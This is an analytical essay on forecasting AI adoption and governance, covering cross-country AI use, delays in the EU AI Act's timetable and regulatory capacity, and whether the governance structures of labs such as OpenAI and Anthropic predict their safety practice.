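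With six attempts and 35 countries, one fairly strong correlation could easily be luck. The result for training would probably survive a correction for the number of attempts, but the result for abstract work probably would not. Workers reported their AI use in the same interview as any training from the past 12 months, so it is unclear which came first. Some employers may have arranged courses because their staff had started using AI. Among individual workers, training did not clearly strengthen the link between exposure and use once the model included their education and type of work. A national training system might still help people who took no course that year, but this survey can't show that it does.

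Patterns from the first years of a technology can also fade quickly. In 2024, in the most exposed fifth of occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use AI. Bick and colleagues found much smaller differences between men and women by late 2025. A forecast of who would use AI in 2026 based on the 2024 survey would probably have overstated the importance of gender, and might have overstated the importance of training too.

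### Does employer encouragement cause use?

Bick and colleagues (2026) also studied why American workers use AI more than European workers. According to *From Exposure to Adoption*, differences in demographics, the mix of firms and employer encouragement account for most of the gap, and encouragement is the strongest predictor. Employers encourage AI use by providing tools, training staff or formally endorsing it. Better-managed organisations encourage it more.

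Employer encouragement can "account for" a gap in AI use without causing it. Suppose that in both the United States and Europe, 60 percent of encouraged workers use AI and 20 percent of other workers do, but employers encourage half of American workers and a quarter of European ones. Use will then be 40 percent in the United States and 30 percent in Europe, and encouragement will account for the entire gap. The arithmetic would be the same if encouragement had no effect and managers simply endorsed AI wherever their staff were already using it.

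Some evidence suggests that employers influence AI use. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark and found that AI use was much more common, and heavier, where employers encouraged it. Non-users often cited employer restrictions as a reason. These reports are more persuasive than the correlation with encouragement, because employers are unlikely to ban AI in response to workers' lack of interest. But the most common reason non-users gave was that they needed training, and some who blamed a restriction might not use AI even if it were lifted.

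Evidence from Germany suggests that workers' use of AI can also lead employers to encourage it. Melanie Arntz and colleagues found that workers there often started using AI informally, without waiting for their employer. An employer who later buys licences and announces an AI policy will appear in a survey as encouraging AI use, even though the staff were already using it. Good management could also explain both use and encouragement, if well-run firms hire people who like new tools and buy those tools early.

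A large company could largely settle whether encouragement increases AI use by choosing offices at random and promoting AI there six months before the others. If use rose no faster in the early offices, that would mean companies mostly encourage AI because their employees already use it.

Even a clear effect would only partly help an institutional forecaster. Encouragement is a management decision that can change within a week, and in 2022 nobody could have looked up which firms would encourage using a product that barely existed. Management quality is more promising because it changes slowly, and economists had measured it in many countries long before ChatGPT. A forecaster could have used those scores to predict where employers would promote AI. Workers' ages and the mix of large and small firms are useful predictors, but they are not institutions, although labour and competition law affect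 the mix of firms.

### Do readiness scores predict adoption?

Several organisations score how prepared countries are for AI. The consultancy Oxford Insights has ranked governments since 2017. The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index, published in 2020 and 2022, covers digital government more generally. The International Monetary Fund's 2024 AI Preparedness Index combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation.

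Scores published before 2023 are the closest thing to institutional forecasts of national AI adoption, because their authors could not have known which countries would take up ChatGPT. The IMF's index came too late to count, because its authors chose what to include after the first figures on ChatGPT use were public, even though some of the data is older.

A simple test would fit this equation:

use in 2026 = a + b × log(income in 2022) + c × readiness in 2022 + error

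A researcher would estimate a, b and c from half of the countries and predict use in the other half, then repeat both steps without the readiness term. If the readiness scores contain useful information beyond income, the predictions will be worse without them. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so it is unknown whether the scores would have improved the predictions.

The United States came first in the 2022 Oxford Insights ranking, followed by Singapore and the United Kingdom. In Microsoft's table of actual use for the first quarter of 2026, Singapore was second, the United Kingdom eighth and the United States 21st. Three countries are too few to show whether the index predicts use, but the American result suggests a weakness in it. One of the index's three parts scores the technology sector, and America's lead there has not brought equally broad use.

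The parts of each index therefore need separate tests. Digital infrastructure would probably predict Microsoft's estimates well, partly because those estimates are adjusted for internet access, but that would not show that governance matters. Many governance scores give credit for publishing a strategy or passing a law, whether or not anyone carries it out.

The closest existing work uses data from after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Wang (2026) compared countries by their web traffic to AI tools and Google searches for those tools in 2024. Use tended to be higher in countries with a younger population, better digital infrastructure, fluency in English, more foreign investment, a larger service sector and a better-educated workforce. Policy can influence most of these factors, but none of them is itself a rule.

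### The Emirates and Singapore

Exposure scores would have badly underpredicted AI use in the Emirates. The country's exposure score is 0.281, compared with 0.323 for America, and the fitted line in *The Jagged Global Economy* implies that AI use should be about 9 percentage points lower in the Emirates than in America. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 39 points higher.

In Singapore, 74 percent of workers have white-collar jobs, compared with 61 percent in the United States. In the model that combines white-collar share and income, this difference accounts for about 5 points of the 32-point gap in AI use between the two countries, and Singapore's higher income accounts for perhaps one more.

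Microsoft attributes high AI use to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI training and government use of AI, and cites Norway, Ireland, France, Spain and the two leaders as examples. The explanation is plausible. A government that uses AI makes it familiar and shows that it is acceptable, and the Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017. But Microsoft chose its examples from the top of its own table, and it sells much of what it recommends governments buy. A fair test would start with every country that invested early. Canada adopted a national AI strategy in the same year the Emirates appointed its minister, and it ranked 15th in the first quarter of 2026, with a usage rate of 37.3 percent.

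Other explanations are also incomplete. Models have usually worked best in English, which may help explain the high use in Singapore and the Emirates, where English is widely spoken. It doesn't explain why France and Spain rank above the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and the United States. Foreigners, many of whom came to work, make up most of the population of the Emirates, so the country's working-age population is unusual in ways that have little to do with AI policy. Singapore is a city, so it might be fairer to compare it with New York or London than with a whole country. Either of these differences could explain part of the lead, but we can't tell how much from Microsoft's national averages.

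South Korea's AI use grew unusually fast. Microsoft reports that 23 of the 25 leading countries gained between 2.0 and 3.8 percentage points from the second half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The other two, the Emirates and South Korea, gained 6.1 and 6.4. South Korea rose from 18th at the end of 2025 to 12th by the second quarter of 2026, according to InfoQuest (อินโฟเควสท์). A forecast that copied the old ranking would have missed this rise, and so would one based on institutional variables that had not changed.

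Microsoft thinks better models explain much of the rise in AI use in South Korea. GPT-5 was much better in Korean than earlier models, and ChatGPT use there surged after the model's release. Japan's rise fits the same explanation. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, scores on a general knowledge test rose from 50 to 80 percent in Japanese and from 70 to 89 percent in English, so the gap between the languages halved. Japan climbed from 56th place in AI use in the first half of 2025 to 48th in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter its use rose by about a tenth, from 22.5 to 24.7 percent, which IT之家 reports was the largest proportional increase.

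If Microsoft is right, capability trends can help predict differences between countries, as long as forecasters track each language separately. The evidence so far is mostly about timing, and Microsoft acknowledges that new Japanese government policies also took effect in the same period. Thailand, Mongolia and Turkey were also among the countries where AI use grew fastest, but the multilingual test Microsoft cites doesn't include Thai, Mongolian or Turkish. Researchers could check the explanation by measuring each new model in many languages and comparing the gains with later changes in use.

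### Breadth and depth of use

These comparisons mainly measure how many people use AI or how many messages they send. OpenAI has also compared countries by depth, meaning how far people use its products' more advanced features, and found that income alone does not explain the differences. Income predicts volume much better, accounting by itself for 87 percent of the variation in countries' ranking by ChatGPT messages per person in *The Jagged Global Economy*.

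Differences in depth of use between countries may reflect who the users are, so they don't by themselves show that institutions matter. In a country where few people use ChatGPT, those who do are likely to be programmers, students and enthusiasts, so the average user may be advanced. As use spreads to people who only want a recipe or a letter, the average depth of use will fall even if no one uses the product less. To isolate the effect of institutions, a researcher would need to compare similar users, such as software developers, in countries with different rules.

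For a forecaster, how deeply a country uses AI may matter more than how many of its people use it. Hospitals in country B could block AI from reading X-rays while most of their radiologists used a chatbot at home, and Microsoft would count those radiologists as users.

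## Does regulatory capacity predict which AI rules take effect?

Country B's payment rule affects hospitals because an insurer applies it to every claim. Many AI rules have no such enforcer yet, so regulatory capacity should help predict which of them take effect. The European Union's AI Act is the best test so far. In 2024, it set dates for rules that governments still had to prepare for. The rules that depended mainly on the European Commission took effect on time, while those that depended on technical standards and 27 national governments did not. A forecaster who relied on the size of the Commission's AI staff would have expected the wrong rules to be late.

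### Measures of capacity

A forecaster can measure a regulator's staff, budget, pay for technical experts and legal powers, and the time between passing a law and enforcing it. The table compares three bodies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly test advanced models. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until their governments renamed them in 2025.

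The AI Office's staff figures come from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and the British figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The American figures are from 2024 and come from Araujo, Fort and Guest's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

| | EU AI Office | UK institute | US center |
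|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140 (2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | About a dozen (2024) |
| Specialists | More than 40 in the safety unit, mostly technical | About 90 technical staff | – |
| Early funding | €46.5 million | £100 million | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| Power to compel or fine labs | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No |

The AI Office can demand documents from a model's developer, test the model with access to its source code, and require the developer to withdraw the model. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

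Total staff can be a misleading measure of regulatory capacity. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports that the AI Office had about 85 people in December 2024, but only about 30 of them worked on the Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 by the end of 2025. By 2026 the total had risen by about two thirds, but only about 35 people worked on enforcement, according to Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

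Pay and hiring rules help explain the slow growth. Transformer found AI Office salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top labs can earn millions. The office hires only EU citizens, tries to balance nationalities, and takes months to fill a post. The British institute can pay more than the civil service usually does and recruit from nearly any country. But Britain has no AI law for those 250 people to enforce, so their number indicates only how well the government can understand models, not its power to make labs do anything.

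### The AI Act's timetable

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its rules due to apply in stages. It bans some practices, requires certain systems to disclose that they are AI, and puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Its heaviest demands apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety in a regulated product.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
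|---|---|---|
| Bans apply | February 2025 | On time |
| Standards bodies finish technical standards | April 2025 | One adopted in July 2026, several due by April 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | On time |
| All 27 states name their authorities | August 2025 | 9 had done so by June 2026 |
| Commission explains which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | Still a draft in August 2026 |
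| AI Office can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | August 2026 | On time |
| Transparency rules apply | August 2026 | On time, with four more months for some existing systems |
| Rules for high-risk uses apply | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume that its system complies with the Act. Without them, it has to prove compliance in a more complex and expensive way. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared. According to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the Commission later moved the deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, the month when companies would have needed the standards.

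Technical standards for the EU AI Act have been delayed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional measure. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) reports that they adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026. They expected several others only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

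National governments were late too. Each had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess systems before they are sold. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine countries had named both. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the appointments, counted twelve others with a partial arrangement or a proposal and six with neither.

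Euronews (2025) reported that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the member states adopted the change in July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have applied. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to standards and national authorities that were not ready in time.

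The delay will exempt some systems even after the new dates pass. A maker that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as its design stays the same. An X-ray model that reaches European hospitals in early 2028 could therefore be exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements for years.

### Could someone have forecast the delay in 2024?

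In June 2024, two Dutch regulators publicly warned their government that it had to decide soon who would supervise AI, and that the authorities needed enough money and staff in time (RDI, 2024). In December 2024, Sven Stevenson of the Dutch data protection authority said that time was starting to run out for the standards (Kroet, 2024).

Standards for several earlier EU laws were also late. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith lists those for medical devices, machinery and cement, where one revision took more than a decade. The closest precedent is the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. In 2023 the Commission moved their start from August 2024 to August 2025 because the standards were not ready. Smith was explaining a delay, so he had reason to pick laws with late standards, and a base rate would also have to include laws whose standards were on time. Still, someone who knew about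 the radio rules in 2024 had good reason to expect the high-risk AI rules to be delayed by at least a year.

Delays in setting up national authorities were a weaker sign that a rule would take effect late. The EU's data protection law applied on schedule in May 2018, although many governments had not finished the national laws that went with it.

Broader measures of capacity would have been poor predictors. Voss warned about the AI Office, but the rules for general-purpose models, which that office supervises, kept their dates. A legal duty can take effect even if few people are there to enforce it, but companies can't easily follow a technical requirement that nobody has yet spelled out, so legislators have a much stronger reason to postpone it.

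General administrative quality doesn't predict well which member states had named their authorities either. Denmark and Finland, which usually rate among the best-run countries, had named both by June 2026, but so had Hungary and Cyprus. The Netherlands and Sweden had only proposals, and Estonia, famous for its digital government, had named neither. Spain set up an AI agency in 2023, before the Act passed, but still had only a draft law naming its notifying authority. The Dutch government published its own draft more than eight months after the deadline, despite its regulators' advice, according to Pinsent Masons (2026).

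The need to pass a law often delayed these countries. All 27 completed the related task of listing the bodies that protect fundamental rights, probably because they could name existing ones. The stage a bill had reached in each parliament would have predicted the delays better than the number of officials.

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did well on whether the EU AI Act would pass and what it would cover. The last forecast recorded in *Passing of the AI Act* (Schoenegger, 2021) was 30 May 2024, and the Act passed on 21 May. The final forecast in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (Metaculus, 2023) was 99 percent, and the answer was yes, for a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0002. But both forecasts were made when the result was near or already clear.

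Questions about what regulators would do are harder. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) gave a 35 percent chance that the Commission would formally name a model as a systemic risk by the end of the year. That forecast scores 0.245 if the Commission did not and 0.845 if it did, but neither score alone would be much evidence of skill.

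The Act's timetable can also count as a forecast. The table above lists six dates on which rules or powers were to take effect, and four of them held. A forecaster who was certain of all six would have a Brier score of 0.67, worse than the 0.5 from answering 50 percent each time. A forecaster who in 2024 gave 90 percent to the four dates that did not depend on standards and 40 percent to the two that did would have scored 0.12. The 90 and 40 percent figures come from hindsight, and one regulation moved both missed dates, so the exercise shows only how much a forecaster could have gained by asking what each rule needed before it could work.

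The standards bodies' April 2025 forecast that they would finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*) was too optimistic, but in September 2025 they correctly projected the first standards for the second half of 2026.

### Lobbying and trade pressure

Companies wanted the delay as well. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months for the high-risk rules in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause. The following month President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

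Trade pressure explains the pattern of delays poorly. Most of the leading general-purpose models are American, so an EU yielding to US pressure would have postponed the rules for those models first, but it kept those rules on schedule. The rules it did postpone apply to many European manufacturers, banks and employers, so domestic lobbying explains the delay just as well as a shortage of standards does.

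Other parts of the European Union's Omnibus regulation show clearer signs of lobbying. It moves machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into the rules for that industry, and it weakens employers' duty to teach their staff about AI, although the delay in standards required neither change.

The order of events suggests that limited capacity, more than lobbying, explains the delay itself. Regulators were worried about the standards in 2024, well before the company heads wrote their letter. Bitkom's main argument was that the standards were late, and its case would have been much weaker if they had been ready. But the Commission could still have let the rules apply and relied on interim guidance, and lobbying probably helped to rule that out. The two causes may also overlap, since businesses have representatives on the standards committee and a company that wanted more time could prolong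 the work by arguing over a draft. Smith attributes the late standards to the complexity of the work, the size of the committee and the lack of existing methods to standardise.

### Rules that needed less preparation

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, about four months after the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft and about one month after it published the final text. The agency already kept a register of algorithms and could extend it to chatbots. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative AI services, so it was applying the rules. A general AI law has taken much longer. The Chinese cabinet put one on its legislative plan in 2023. The news site ifeng reported that in November 2026 the country's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation. A forecaster who gave China a single rating of "high" capacity would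 have correctly expected the agency's rules to take effect, but would have wrongly expected the same of the general law.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The state did not have to write technical standards first, because the developers write the frameworks themselves. That allowed the law to take effect quickly, but it also leaves much of the law's content to the developers.

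| Rule | Time from final approval to application | What had to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | 1 month | An agency with a register |
| California's SB 53 | 3 months | Frameworks written by the labs |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 14 months | One central office |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | 42 months, after the delay | Standards and authorities in 27 countries |

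The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needed no new rule to investigate AI companies, because it has had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices since 1938. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. An index that counted AI laws would have missed this investigation and given the federal government a score near zero.

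Britain has the opposite combination, with many experts and no AI law. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a bill. Two months later, according to the magazine Business Quarter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed international principles on human control of AI, which Britain would pursue through its 2027 G20 presidency, and indicated that these should come before a bill. That choice was political, and the government's technical capacity didn't predict it.

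### Do capability shocks create capacity?

Another view is that regulatory capacity mostly results from progress in AI. Governments build it when a new model alarms them, so forecasters should watch the models. The history of the safety institutes supports this view. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2023 Britain announced a taskforce on such models with an initial £100 million, and in November it turned the taskforce into the first AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. British institutions had hardly changed since 2021, so they can't explain why Britain acted in 2023.

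Institutions help explain what each government built. The same models were on sale across the rich world, but Araujo and colleagues found AI safety institutes in only seven jurisdictions by October 2024. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, told Transformer that it was set up outside much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office therefore has powers that the British institute still lacks, though it has struggled to hire.

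The events of 2026 fit the same division. After news about Anthropic's Mythos model, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had enough technical staff to enforce its rules. The reply was that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, still short of the roughly 160 it had planned to have by the end of 2025. The EU added legal powers faster than it added staff. In response to apps that had recently spread widely, the Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after legislators adopted it.

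In the autumn, governments mostly responded with what they already had. The FTC used an old power, Burnham proposed a diplomatic agreement, and Chinese officials promised to speed up a law that had been in preparation for years. Regulators may get more money and staff later, as they did after 2023. A six-month forecast can therefore treat regulatory capacity as fixed, but a three-year forecast has to allow for the chance that a more capable model leads governments to expand it.

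### Rules passed, rules enforced and conduct changed

Forecasts about which rules will pass are easy to score because official journals record the results, but there are fewer records of enforcement. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and the nearest precedent, the EU's Digital Services Act, suggests that fines will take a long time. The Act's duties for large online platforms began in August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Its first fine, against X, came in December 2025, after 28 months. The same interval would put the first fine for a general-purpose model in December 2028. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on one precedent, and the team that enforced the platform rules had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases.

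Companies can also change their conduct before anyone enforces a rule. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, almost a year before the AI Office could compel them to act. Meta refused to sign. Signing is only a promise, however, and doesn't show whether labs have changed their safety practices, for example by testing their models more carefully.

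*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on conduct, reviewing 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. It finds that awareness of the risks had grown and that work to reduce them had become more professional and routine, but that staff still lacked training and support from their employers. It recommends that policymakers use the signal that expected regulation sends to companies. The review can't establish how much expected regulation changes companies' conduct, because two thirds of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80 percent of the studies included Americans, whose federal government had passed no general AI law, so much of the change probably had other causes, such as customers' demands or fear of bad publicity.

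The AI Act should eventually provide better data, because companies will have to register high-risk systems in a central EU database before deploying them. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission has also postponed this requirement, to the second half of 2027.

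## Does a lab's governance structure predict its safety practice?

A lab's governance structure has so far been more useful for ranking labs on safety than for predicting what any of them would do next. Few governments yet enforce rules on how labs test their models, so people inside the labs still make most of those decisions, and the governance structure determines who can overrule them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body with a public mission chooses at least a majority of the directors, and those two companies get the highest grades in the main independent index of AI safety. But both have weakened safety promises, and so have labs with ordinary structures.

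### Who can remove the chief executive

| Lab | Who controls it | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation with 26% of the equity | The company's board, which the foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | A trust that picks four of seven directors, and founders with 50.1% of most other votes | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half of the votes | Alphabet's management |
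| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | In practice, only Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | In practice, only Musk |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | In practice, only Liang |

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. The directors can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the foundation can replace them if they refuse. But many people sit on both boards, so the foundation's board would often be overruling its own members.

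After an internal group assesses the risks, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him some distance from the business.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds one and uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of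 the votes on general matters and in elections for the remaining directors. The founders had no extra voting power before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

In principle, the trust can have Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed by choosing directors willing to do it, but this would have been difficult in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), lists six directors at that time: Amodei, his sister Daniela, one elected by investors, and three appointed by the trust. The trust had not filled a seventh seat, which had been empty since May. Its three appointees could not have outvoted the other three directors unless a conflict of interest kept one of the Amodeis out of the vote.

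Others can also overrule the trust. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. According to loops, the trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. Employees get their own shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

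The trustees don't run the company either, since the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees. In October, four of the five seats had trustees: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

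The other labs have simpler structures. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal status. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Meta's directors could formally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them. Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and holds most of the votes there. Liang held most of DeepSeek's shares, according to corporate records from 2025. Share ownership may be a weaker guide to control in China, where Jack Ma gave up control of the payments company Ant Group in 2023 after regulators stopped its listing.

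### How the labs score

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence on 37 indicators that the institute had gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each company's overall score is the average of its domain grades, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The table leaves out two domains, existential safety and information sharing.

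| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Governance | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C- | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- |
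| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

Using the overall score to test whether governance predicts safety is partly circular, because the score includes governance indicators. One is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, so Anthropic gets credit for having a trust whether or not the trust has ever changed a decision. The safety frameworks domain also includes an indicator for independent oversight. Companies can earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

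The circularity has little effect on the ranking. With the letter grades converted to points, leaving out the governance domain keeps the top four companies in the same order and shrinks Anthropic's lead over OpenAI by about a quarter, from 0.45 to 0.34. These figures are approximate because the institute publishes only letter grades for each domain.

The risk assessment domain is a better measure of practice, because the panel was supposed to grade tests that companies had carried out and ignore their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead, so a trust, a foundation and an ordinary subsidiary scored about the same. Founder-controlled Meta and xAI did worse, but so did Mistral, a French company with several large outside investors.

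In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files needed to run a model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had disclosed, so a lab with excellent but secret security would also have got zero. The Future of Life Institute's panel had the same problem, and the institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

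Anthropic ranks first in comparisons of published safety frameworks, which set out how labs will find and handle dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8 percent to Anthropic's 35 percent. This doesn't independently confirm the index's grades for frameworks, because Stelling and her colleagues work for SaferAI, which supplied the institute with indicators and evidence for that domain.

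### The OpenAI board crisis of 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this and owed no duty to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

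Someone who had read OpenAI's charter in October 2023 could have known that the board could dismiss Altman, but would probably have been wrong about who would be in charge a week later. In North's terms, the formal rule was clear but enforcement was missing. The charter gave the directors control of the legal entity, but much of the company's value lay in its researchers, who could leave, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied.

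The crisis is weaker evidence about safety practice. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the dismissal. No one has shown that the directors were trying to stop or slow a particular model. The crisis does show that a board can hold the power to dismiss a chief executive and be unable to use it, which matters to anyone reading about the same power in Anthropic's prospectus.

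### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the non-profit would mainly have run charitable projects with its share of the company's wealth. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They had a say because OpenAI began as a charity, and state officials supervise how charities use their assets. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals.

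OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, and that decision still limited what the company could do ten years later. Such persistence makes institutions useful to forecasters, but here it applied to who controls the company, not to its safety rules. OpenAI loosened those rules in April 2025, before the restructuring, while the non-profit was still in full control. It revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

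OpenAI's overall grade then fell from C+ to C between winter 2025 and summer 2026, although the memorandum had strengthened its safety committee on paper. The restructuring may have had little to do with the fall, because the institute had also added indicators for military use and serious incidents, and a new expert had joined the panel. The panel still wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the internal group that assesses risks.

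Outsiders may never learn whether the committee works. It could persuade managers to delay a model without anyone announcing the delay, or it could approve everything. Aprill says it is hard to judge how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or releasing models if its safeguards were inadequate for their dangers. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the promise to pause unilaterally with commitments to publish regular risk reports and submit some of them to outside review.

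Under the previous version, the board had to approve any change after consulting the trust. This gave the trustees a chance to object, but the trust doesn't have to publish anything, so nobody outside knows whether they did. The trustees also had less power at the time than Anthropic's description of the trust suggests. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trust would elect a gradually increasing number of directors, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* ties the increases to dates and amounts of funding.

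Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, took the trust's fourth seat in April 2026, two months after the February change. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October. The trust's appointees had by then held a majority of the seven seats for only a few weeks, all of them after the change, so the February decision was not a clean test of a trust with a majority. But the five-month vacancy should lower a forecaster's estimate of how often trustees will use their powers.

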